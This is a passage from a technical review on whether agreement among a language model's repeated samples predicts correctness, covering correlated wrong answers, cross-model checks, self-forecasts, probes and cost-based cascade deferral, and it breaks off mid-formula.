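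Weighted and plain voting gave the same result 98.5% of the time, probably because a large majority is hard to outweigh. If seven samples give the same wrong answer and one gives the right one, the correct sample wins only if its weight is more than seven times the average weight of the others. A confidence signal can also have opposite implications in different settings. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer token counted in favour of an answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

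### Stable preferences and dependent samples

Wrong samples can agree because the model strongly favours one wrong answer to the question. If the samples are independent, they will agree as often as that answer's probability implies. Samples could also agree more often than that if something about a particular batch pushes them all towards the same answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two sources of agreement in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

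They start with Ding's data and call each set of 50 samples a run. For a run whose majority answer is wrong, they use the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulate runs of independent samples with those probabilities, keep the simulated runs with a wrong majority, and compute

φ = (average majority share in the simulated runs) / (average majority share in the real runs).

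If agreement averages 0.80 in the real runs and 0.60 in the simulated ones, φ is 0.75, so stable preferences account for three quarters of the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, φ ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and from 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues then collected new samples from five open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B. They took four runs of 32 samples for each question, all with the same protocol. Here φ was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both benchmarks, and simulations showed that error in the estimated preferences explains the excess over 1. φ should be 1 in this experiment, because separate calls with the same prompt and settings are independent draws.

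The lower values for the GPT-4.1 models are probably due at least partly to differences between participants' prompts. Suppose half of the prompts lead a model to answer 12 in 80% of samples and 20 in the rest, the other half do the reverse, and both answers are wrong. Each real run then has a majority share of about 0.8. When many runs are pooled, the two answers are equally common, so the simulated majority share is only a little over 0.5. The unexplained agreement in this example comes entirely from mixing prompts.

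Two results fit this account. GPT-4.1-mini with direct prompts had the lowest φ on both benchmarks, and it also had nearly seven runs per question, compared with about two and a half for the others. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the preferences vary from run to run in the simulation, the simulated agreement on AIME exceeded the real agreement by 40% to 110%. Such variation could explain the gap, but the simulation overshoots too much to measure it accurately. They conclude that their data cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling procedure.

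When all the samples come from one prompt, a wrong consensus is the model's preferred answer, and drawing more samples will keep producing the same consensus. Changing the prompt may reveal more. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same question, the majority answer differed in 40% of GPQA cases and 82% of AIME cases. Even when at least 98% of the samples in a GPQA run agreed, the other run had a different majority answer 17% of the time.

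### Confident failures in generated code

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) study a related problem, which they call overconfident failure: a program fails its tests despite a high reliability score. Their main score is the average probability the model gave the program's tokens. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder.

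On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the average token probability of correct and incorrect programs differed by at most 0.02. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama's incorrect programs had a higher average (0.956) than its correct ones (0.943). For both CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, none of the tenth of programs with the highest average probability passed, although a random tenth would have contained about seven correct programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder. The score worked better on MBPP+, where 66% of CodeLlama's highest-scoring tenth passed, compared with 46% of all its programs.

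Samples can differ even when every token has a high probability. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance that a second sample repeats a 100-token program token for token is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The two programs may still behave identically, but only running them can show that. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried three measures of similarity among up to ten sampled programs. These predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63, well below what other researchers achieved by clustering programs by their outputs.

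Even with 50 programs sampled per task, CodeLlama never solved about 90 of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, DeepSeek-Coder about 57, and the other two models 45 to 50 each. The models solved most tasks either reliably or not at all. These counts don't show whether the failing programs for a task behaved alike. In Richter and Papadakis's experiments, all of GPT-4.1-mini's programs did on some MBPP tasks.

### Where the shared answer comes from

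No study has traced a large set of self-consistent errors to their causes, but there is some evidence for four of them.

**Misread prompts.** A model that always interprets an unclear request the same way will give consistent answers to a question the user did not ask, as in the MBPP task about the maximum of a mixed list. Models rarely say that they have chosen an interpretation. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context. Only 5.7% stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context before answering, and 52% of the answers to such questions were wrong. The study did not test whether repeated samples choose the same interpretation.

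Models also misread clear requests. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe an MBPP task that asks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a program that checks whether the number is the sum of two squares. This program returns "false" for 3, but the right output is "true" because 3 = 4 − 1. The prompt had told the model to write "I don't know" unless it was more than 95% confident.

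**Memorised shortcuts and misconceptions.** If the training text contains one popular mistake, the model may learn it as firmly as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training small models, with up to 86 million parameters, on text that included false rules. The models preferred the true completion in 47% of paired comparisons when all the false statements followed one consistent rule, 79% when there were two competing false rules, and 83% when there were three.

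Adding false rules did not raise the probability of the true completion relative to all the false ones together. It was 48% with one false rule, 48% with two and 42% with three. With one false rule, the remaining 52% belongs to a single wrong answer, which wins a vote. If two false rules share that 52% equally, each wrong answer has 26% and the true one wins with the same 48%. These are tiny models trained on artificial errors, so the experiment shows how a coherent misconception could produce wrong agreement, but not how often this happens in large models.

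Errors that recur in models from different companies also suggest a common source. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. This is about twice as often as their overall preferences for particular answer letters would predict. Flawed questions could produce the same pattern.

**Option position.** Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew 50 samples for each order. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though these drops are uncertain because there were so few questions. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on only 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A letter's high majority share can therefore be partly due to its place in the list.

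This effect seems smaller in newer general-purpose models. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,700 questions eight times with the options in the original order and eight times with them in different orders. They tested GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. The share of questions on which a model changed its answer was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher when the options were reordered than when the question was simply repeated.

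The increase was about 26 points for Jev, a model designed to choose directly from a list of options. One open imitation of Jev, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, always selects the option with the highest probability, so it answered each question the same way in all eight repetitions. When the order of the options changed, 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong at least once. Agreement under repetition was perfect for every question, so it could not be used to predict which answers would change.

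A preference for certain option positions cannot easily explain Althoubi's results, since both modes of Qwen3 saw the options in the same order. Reasoning could still change how strongly that preference affects the answer, but the collision index also rose on mathematics problems that had no options.

**Training that narrows outputs.** Training after the initial learning from text can make a model more certain without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average token probability of its incorrect programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but OpenCoder's ability to separate correct from incorrect programs hardly changed. DeepSeek-Coder also became more certain about its incorrect programs, but its AUROC, a measure of that ability, improved from 0.44 to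 0.57. Ding suggests that a similar effect may explain GPT-4.1's repeated errors, but did not test this.

Althoubi's experiment points to a different kind of narrowing. The weights are the same in both modes, so training alone cannot explain the difference between them. Althoubi suggests that the model settles on an answer during its chain of reasoning, before writing the answer out, so the probability of the answer token reflects how strongly the preceding reasoning favors that answer.

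### Agreement still predicts correctness

A model's answers can agree closely on most of the questions it gets wrong, even when agreement is a good predictor of correctness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They scored the consistency of the answers to the original and its variants from 0 to 1.

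| | Consistency of at least 0.8 | Consistency below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |
| Error rate | 5.8% | 33.7% |

Sixty percent of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the wrong answer was identical in every variant. The odds of an error were about eight times higher when consistency was low, but most errors still fell in the high-consistency group because it contained 90% of the cases.

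Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to perfect consistency reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all cases.

Other studies also find a positive relationship between agreement and correctness. For the two Qwen3 models, Althoubi reports that agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks. The reasoning mode had the lower figure in each comparison. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same relationship in models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. An increase of 0.1 in concentration across runs raised the odds of a correct answer by 39%. But 13.4% of the errors were stable, and in nearly all of these the model gave the same wrong answer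 in all 20 runs.

A modest AUROC on a multiple-choice benchmark does not necessarily mean that agreement is a weak signal there. Althoubi derives an upper limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and that no signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If the model's accuracy is a and a guess succeeds with probability c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and AUROC can be at most

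(K + (1 − K)c/2) / a.

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, so K is 0.18 and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. This limits AUROC to 0.735, which makes the observed 0.605 look less poor. The formula doesn't account for questions on which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

The relationship also holds for models from late 2026. The six general-purpose models that Song and colleagues tested were wrong on about 28% to 44% of the questions in a single attempt. Even when a model chose the same answer in all eight option orders, it was wrong 17.8% to 21.5% of the time. Song and colleagues requested low reasoning effort and used questions from SuperGPQA and a set of law exams, so these rates may not apply to other settings or easier questions.

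How much unanimity is worth depends heavily on difficulty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per question on four medical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions, unanimous answers were about half as common as on the other benchmarks. Agreement therefore fell as the questions became harder, but it fell much less than accuracy did. A threshold calibrated on MedQA would have accepted all the unanimous MedXpertQA answers, although nearly four in five were wrong.

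## Do other signals predict success better?

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement among the samples cannot reveal the mistake, but other signals might. A second model may answer differently, the model may be able to predict its own success, and a separate predictor may detect a type of problem that the model usually gets wrong. These signals differ in the compute and access they need, and in whether they are available before the model attempts the problem.

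| Signal | Work per problem | Access | Available before any solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with itself | Several solutions | Outputs | No |
| Agreement between models | Several solutions, shared among the models | Outputs of two or more comparable models | No |
| Second model's surprise at an answer | One solution and one reading of it | Second model's token probabilities | No |
| Stated confidence | One extra response | Outputs | Yes, if the user asks first |
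| Trained self-assessment | About 150 tokens | Model weights and labelled problems | Yes |
| Predictor that reads the prompt | Almost none | Marked results from past problems | Yes |
| Probe of the model's internal state | One reading of the problem | Internal state and labelled problems | Yes, if it reads only the problem |

### Pooling samples from two models

Wei and colleagues draw half of their programs from one model and half from another, group them all by behaviour, and compute the entropy of the combined groups. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' distributions over behaviours, this ensemble semantic entropy is the entropy of their average, (p₁ + p₂)/2. It splits exactly into two parts:

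ensemble entropy = average entropy within each model + divergence between the models.

The second part, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. For two models it can be at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which it reaches when they have no behaviour in common.

Suppose all of the first model's leap-year programs ignore the century rule, while all of the second's treat every century year as an ordinary year, even 2000. Each model's programs all behave the same way, so the entropy within each model is zero. The ensemble entropy is 0.69, which correctly indicates a problem. But it would also be 0.69 if the first model were always right and the second always wrong. High ensemble entropy is therefore weak evidence that neither model can solve the task.

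Wei and colleagues tested how often pooling programs from two models breaks up a false consensus. They drew six programs for each of the easier LiveCodeBench problems and looked at problems where at least three programs were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five shared one wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure was 6%. Part of this drop is automatic, since three programs from one model cannot fill a cluster of five. The 6% is still informative because such a cluster must include wrong programs from both models.

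Pooling also improved decisions about when to abstain. Wei and colleagues set the threshold to accept 5% of wrong programs and measured the share of correct programs it accepted. Adding a second model raised this share from 40% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B.

Adding a second model improved the correlation with correctness less consistently. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened it from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had a correlation of −0.74. Adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120b did not improve the correlation.

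Wei and colleagues use the measure in a cascade called Cas. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each write five programs, revise them using the problem's public tests, and discard those that still fail. The system then computes

score = 0.5 × (share of programs that pass) − 0.5 × (entropy of the passing programs, scaled from 0 to 1).

Cas returns a program from the largest cluster if the score is at least 0.3, and otherwise passes the problem to a stronger model. If eight of ten programs pass and all behave alike, the score is 0.4 and Cas returns one of them. If those eight split evenly between two behaviours, the score is −0.1 and Cas passes the problem to the stronger model.

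With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the stronger model, Cas solved 86.1% of the problems. Using the stronger model for everything, with 20 samples and repeated debugging, solved 87.7% but took almost three times as much compute. Cas returned a program at the first stage for 70% of problems, and 92% of those programs were correct. With Qwen3-Coder-30B alone at the first stage, 87% of the programs returned there were correct.

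The public tests mattered even more, though many users don't have such tests. When entropy was the only criterion for acceptance, only 74% of the programs returned at the first stage were correct.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Engineers used a similar idea long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions give. The method assumes that the versions fail independently.

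*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided whether simulated radar signals justified launching an interceptor. All 27 passed 200 acceptance tests before being run on a million random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, but forgot one of the two angles that indicate a straight line.

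Common teaching cannot easily explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined, because those faults involved programs from both universities. The two researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also caution that the result covers one application and does not show that N-version programming never works. Some of the method's proponents disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

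Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson compared 241 results per input and counted any discrepancy as a failure. When two models give different wrong answers, a user can see that they disagree, so the danger in estimating capability from agreement is that both give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average across 349 models on one leaderboard, and 60% across 71 models on another. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

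A model's name may not show how independent it is of other models. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Ding's small check also found that models from different providers chose some of the same wrong answers.

Models can share so many errors that a majority vote across them is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key could not have known which model to trust.

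The multiple-choice format exaggerates the problem, but models also fail together on open-ended questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on problems from MATH-500. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a faulty reference answer could also make every model appear to fail. Chen does not report whether the models' wrong answers matched.

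Models' errors can be highly correlated even without shared misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the correlation must come from surprising outcomes, because two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make exactly the same error if it doesn't happen.

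Frontier models can share errors even when each one answers consistently. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 finance questions. If the models had failed independently, they would have shared about 45 errors. They shared 282, and both models were highly consistent on 159 of these. Many of the questions were variations on one another, so they are not all independent evidence, but the excess is still large. A second frontier model will therefore fail to catch many of the first one's most consistent mistakes.

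### How much does a different model family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simple case in which two models judge whether a claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%, because p₁p₂ alone accounts for four percentage points. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

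Their measurements follow the same pattern. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 15 open models to judge the claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without labels. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. Counting such contradictions gives a lower bound on how often both models accept a false claim. The count misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since those answers are consistent.

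A second model can still help. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding disagreement between models to entropy within each model outperformed methods based on self-consistency across a wide range of models and datasets. It also reports that the combined measure will underestimate uncertainty when the models share training data or biases. A user who wants a probability should calibrate agreement between models on problems with known answers, as with samples from one model, and should not multiply the models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

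### A second model reads one answer

The second model does not have to solve the problem. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the first model's answer and measure how surprising it finds each token. If an answer has T tokens and the second model gives them probabilities v₁ to v_T, its cross-model perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln v_t).

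When Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability. The resulting high perplexity correctly indicated an error.

The method needs token probabilities only from the second model, so the first can be a closed service. It also takes little compute, because a model can read an existing answer in a single pass but must write a new one token by token. Gorbett and Jana compared the method with other signals on the same questions, using small models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROC on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), TriviaQA (trivia questions, with and without a supporting passage) and GSM8K.

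| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model gives the same answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

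One answer from a second model was a better signal than ten samples from the first on three of the four benchmarks. But the results are averages over only those pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points. On GSM8K, for example, some pairs combined a first model that was right 24% of the time with a second that was right 90%. A second model that accurate is almost an answer key, and the user would do better to return its answer.

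A second model's perplexity can fail to predict errors when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge. On TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5-7B was only one percentage point more accurate than Mistral-7B, Qwen's perplexity predicted Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.85. Perplexity can also penalise a correct answer for unusual wording. Gorbett and Jana did not test this signal on programs. Bouchard and colleagues found that, for programs, a model's own token probabilities were mostly less informative than functional entropy.

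### Asking the model for a forecast

Small models were poor at judging whether an answer was right, but a larger model was much better at judging its own answers. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for the probability that its answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Over 4,151 problems, this stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.885 and an expected calibration error of 0.085.

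They also asked for a forecast before the model attempted each problem. The AUROC was 0.859, but only 329 of the 423 test problems produced a usable forecast, so comparing the two figures does not show how much seeing the answer helps. The model also received information about each problem, including a difficulty rating that a user with a new problem would not have. The forecasts might be worse without that rating.

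Good forecasts do not guarantee large savings in tokens. The same study used the early forecast to decide whether gpt-oss-120b should answer directly or go through several rounds of self-correction. This solved 78.0% of the problems, using an average of 45,000 tokens per problem. Self-correcting on every problem solved 78.5% with an average of 47,600 tokens, so the forecast saved only about 5% of the tokens.

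### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

Asking a model to forecast its own success is most attractive when each attempt takes a lot of computation. Ten samples for an open research problem could mean ten long investigations, while a forecast takes one question. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

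In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1, with access to the literature and computing tools. They excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model settled 9 of the other 87, and the proof checker Lean verified its results.

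| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The forecasts averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 successes. The expected calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Giving every problem a probability of 0.5 would have produced a Brier score of 0.25.

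Some of this overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. If its forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems with forecasts above 0.5 will include many whose forecasts are too high. The study therefore does not show how overconfident the model would be on problems that someone else chose.

The forecasts contained some information about which problems were easier. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. Some problems also had similar solutions, so the nine successes are not fully independent. A mathematician could reasonably use these forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would settle.

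### Training a model to assess itself

A model can get better at predicting its own success by learning from its results. In their work on capability self-assessment, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues labeled which questions a model could solve. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a short rationale and choose whether to solve each question or pass it to a stronger system. The model received a reward of 1 if its choice matched the label and −1 if it did not.

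The training must not damage the ability that the model is learning to assess. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the correct choices without a rationale reduced its performance on mathematics to 13% of its original level, while reinforcement learning kept it at about 100%. Each model's choices were judged against new answers sampled after training, to reflect what it could do by then.

They compared the trained model with other signals on the same mathematics questions. The table gives Qwen3-4B's macro F1, the average of its score for identifying solvable questions and its score for identifying unsolvable ones. A perfect score is 1.

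| Signal | Answers needed first | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained self-assessment | 0 | 0.80 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 1 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.75 |
| Best untrained method that reads only the question | 0 | 0.57 |

Trained self-assessment predicted success slightly better than agreement and used only about 151 tokens per question. However, the labelling rule for mathematics put agreement at a disadvantage, because a question with one right answer and four different wrong ones counted as solvable despite low agreement. Agreement might do better at predicting whether the majority answer is correct.

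The trained models were less reliable on multiple-choice science questions. Across six models, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, compared with 0.75 to 0.89 on mathematics. The method also requires labelled questions and access to the model's weights, so users of a closed model cannot apply it themselves.

### Predictors trained on past results

A separate predictor, often called an assessor, can learn which prompts a model tends to get wrong. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested assessors that use only the prompt. They converted each question's text into a list of numbers and trained a standard classifier to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Their 41 models, four text representations and three classifiers gave 492 combinations.

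Most of these assessors did little better than chance on new questions from the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Results were worse on a different benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested only simple assessors, and better ones may be possible, but the subject and wording of a question seem to be weak predictors of whether a model will get it right.

Choosing between models from the prompt alone is also difficult. Chen trained predictors to pick the best of 15 models for each question. The most successful predictor achieved only 9% of the possible improvement over always using the model that was best overall, and that gain could have been due to chance. When GPT-5-mini made the choice instead, it picked that same model for every question.

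An assessor can learn more from the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it reads the text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In a further comparison by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, which tested Qwen3-4B on mathematics, a probe using the numbers computed from the question had a macro F1 of 0.71, while the model trained to assess itself averaged 0.85 over three training runs. But the probe leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot harm the model's ability to solve problems.

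Probes can also assess existing claims or answers. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, two models' written judgments agreed in accepting 13.3% of false claims, while probes of the same models agreed in accepting 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written judgments, so the probes did better because they were more accurate.

A probe may not work as well on unfamiliar problems. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Zollo and colleagues found a similar weakness in a learned confidence score when they applied it to new data, while the share of 100 samples that agreed stayed well calibrated. Measuring agreement takes far more compute per problem, but it doesn't rely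 on a trained predictor that must transfer to new data.

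## What decisions can the estimate support?

A user who has measured agreement on a problem can return the majority answer, draw more samples, pay for a stronger model or give up. People who train or compare models can use agreement across thousands of problems. When most samples share a wrong answer, it harms some of these decisions much more than others.

### Handing a problem to a stronger model

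Suppose the cheap model in a cascade gives a majority answer that is right with probability a, and the stronger model would be right with probability b. A query to the stronger model costs L and a wrong answer costs V. Returning the cheap answer has an expected cost of (1 − a)V, while passing the problem on costs L + (1 − b)V. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when

b − a > L/V.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule for a two-model cascade has a lower expected cost. The rule leaves out the cost of the cheap samples because the user has already paid for them.

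Suppose a query to the stronger model costs $0.05 and a wrong answer costs $1. The user should pass a problem on if the stronger model's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the cheap model's.

| Majority share | Problems | Cheap model right | Stronger model right | Pass on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 60% | 0.95 | 0.97 | no |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.90 | yes |
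| Below 0.5 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.22 | no |

Agreement is lowest in the bottom row, but the stronger model hardly does better there, so it isn't worth paying for. Abstaining is the best choice for these problems if it costs the user $0.30, since returning an answer has an expected cost of about $0.80. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) notes that deferring at low confidence follows a rule Chow proposed in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer.

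Whether the cascade is worth having depends on the price of an error.

| Policy | Error rate | Cost per problem, errors at $1 | Cost per problem, errors at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 23.0% | $0.240 | $2.31 |
| Pass on the middle row | 14.0% | $0.165 | $1.43 |
| Stronger model only | 12.6% | $0.176 | $1.31 |

The cascade is the cheapest of the three only when an error costs between about $0.17 and $1.79. Above $1.79, the stronger model's small advantage on the easy problems is worth more than the money the cascade saves.

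In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found the same pattern with real prices. They ran three cascades on the hardest questions in MATH, with Qwen3-235B as the stronger model, and got each cheaper model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was right. If waiting time cost nothing, sending every question to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. At $0.50 per minute of waiting, that threshold rose to $10 because Qwen3 was slow. For comparison, they estimate from malpractice payouts that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333.

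One cascade did better than Qwen3 alone even when errors were priced at up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a poor solver but unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson also used that model to grade all the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, though they expect the effect to be small. Their formula for a cascade's error rate shows why recognising mistakes matters. In the invented example, passing a random 30% of the problems to the next model would give an error rate of 19.9%. Passing on the middle row instead lowers it to 14.0%, mostly because the cheap model's errors are concentrated there.

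Cascades based on agreement have worked when the price gap between the models was large. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*, Yue, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew 20 samples from GPT-3.5-turbo and passed the question to GPT-4 if the majority answer's share was too low. GPT-4's output cost 30 times as much. The best versions of the cascade drew some samples as reasoning in words and others as short programs. Over six reasoning datasets, their accuracy was about 0.929, compared with 0.931 for always using GPT-4, at 40% of the cost. A threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 for the majority share was usually enough, because a few samples were wrong even on easy questions. Speculyzer's cascade and the two-model cascade Cas made similar savings on programming problems.

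Agreement among the first model's samples gives information about a, but the rule also needs b. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough if the second model is equally reliable on every problem. Confidence alone can fail if the second model is a specialist, if some reference labels are random, or if the problems change after calibration. Ding's simulated cascade failed for a related reason, since the second model was no better than the first on the questions it received.

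### How many samples to draw

Adaptive-Consistency, the method of Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, stops sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to lose its lead. It uses only the number of votes for the leader, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂. Before any samples, it treats every value of the leader's true share of those votes as equally likely. The probability that this share is above one half is then

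P = 1 − I(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1),

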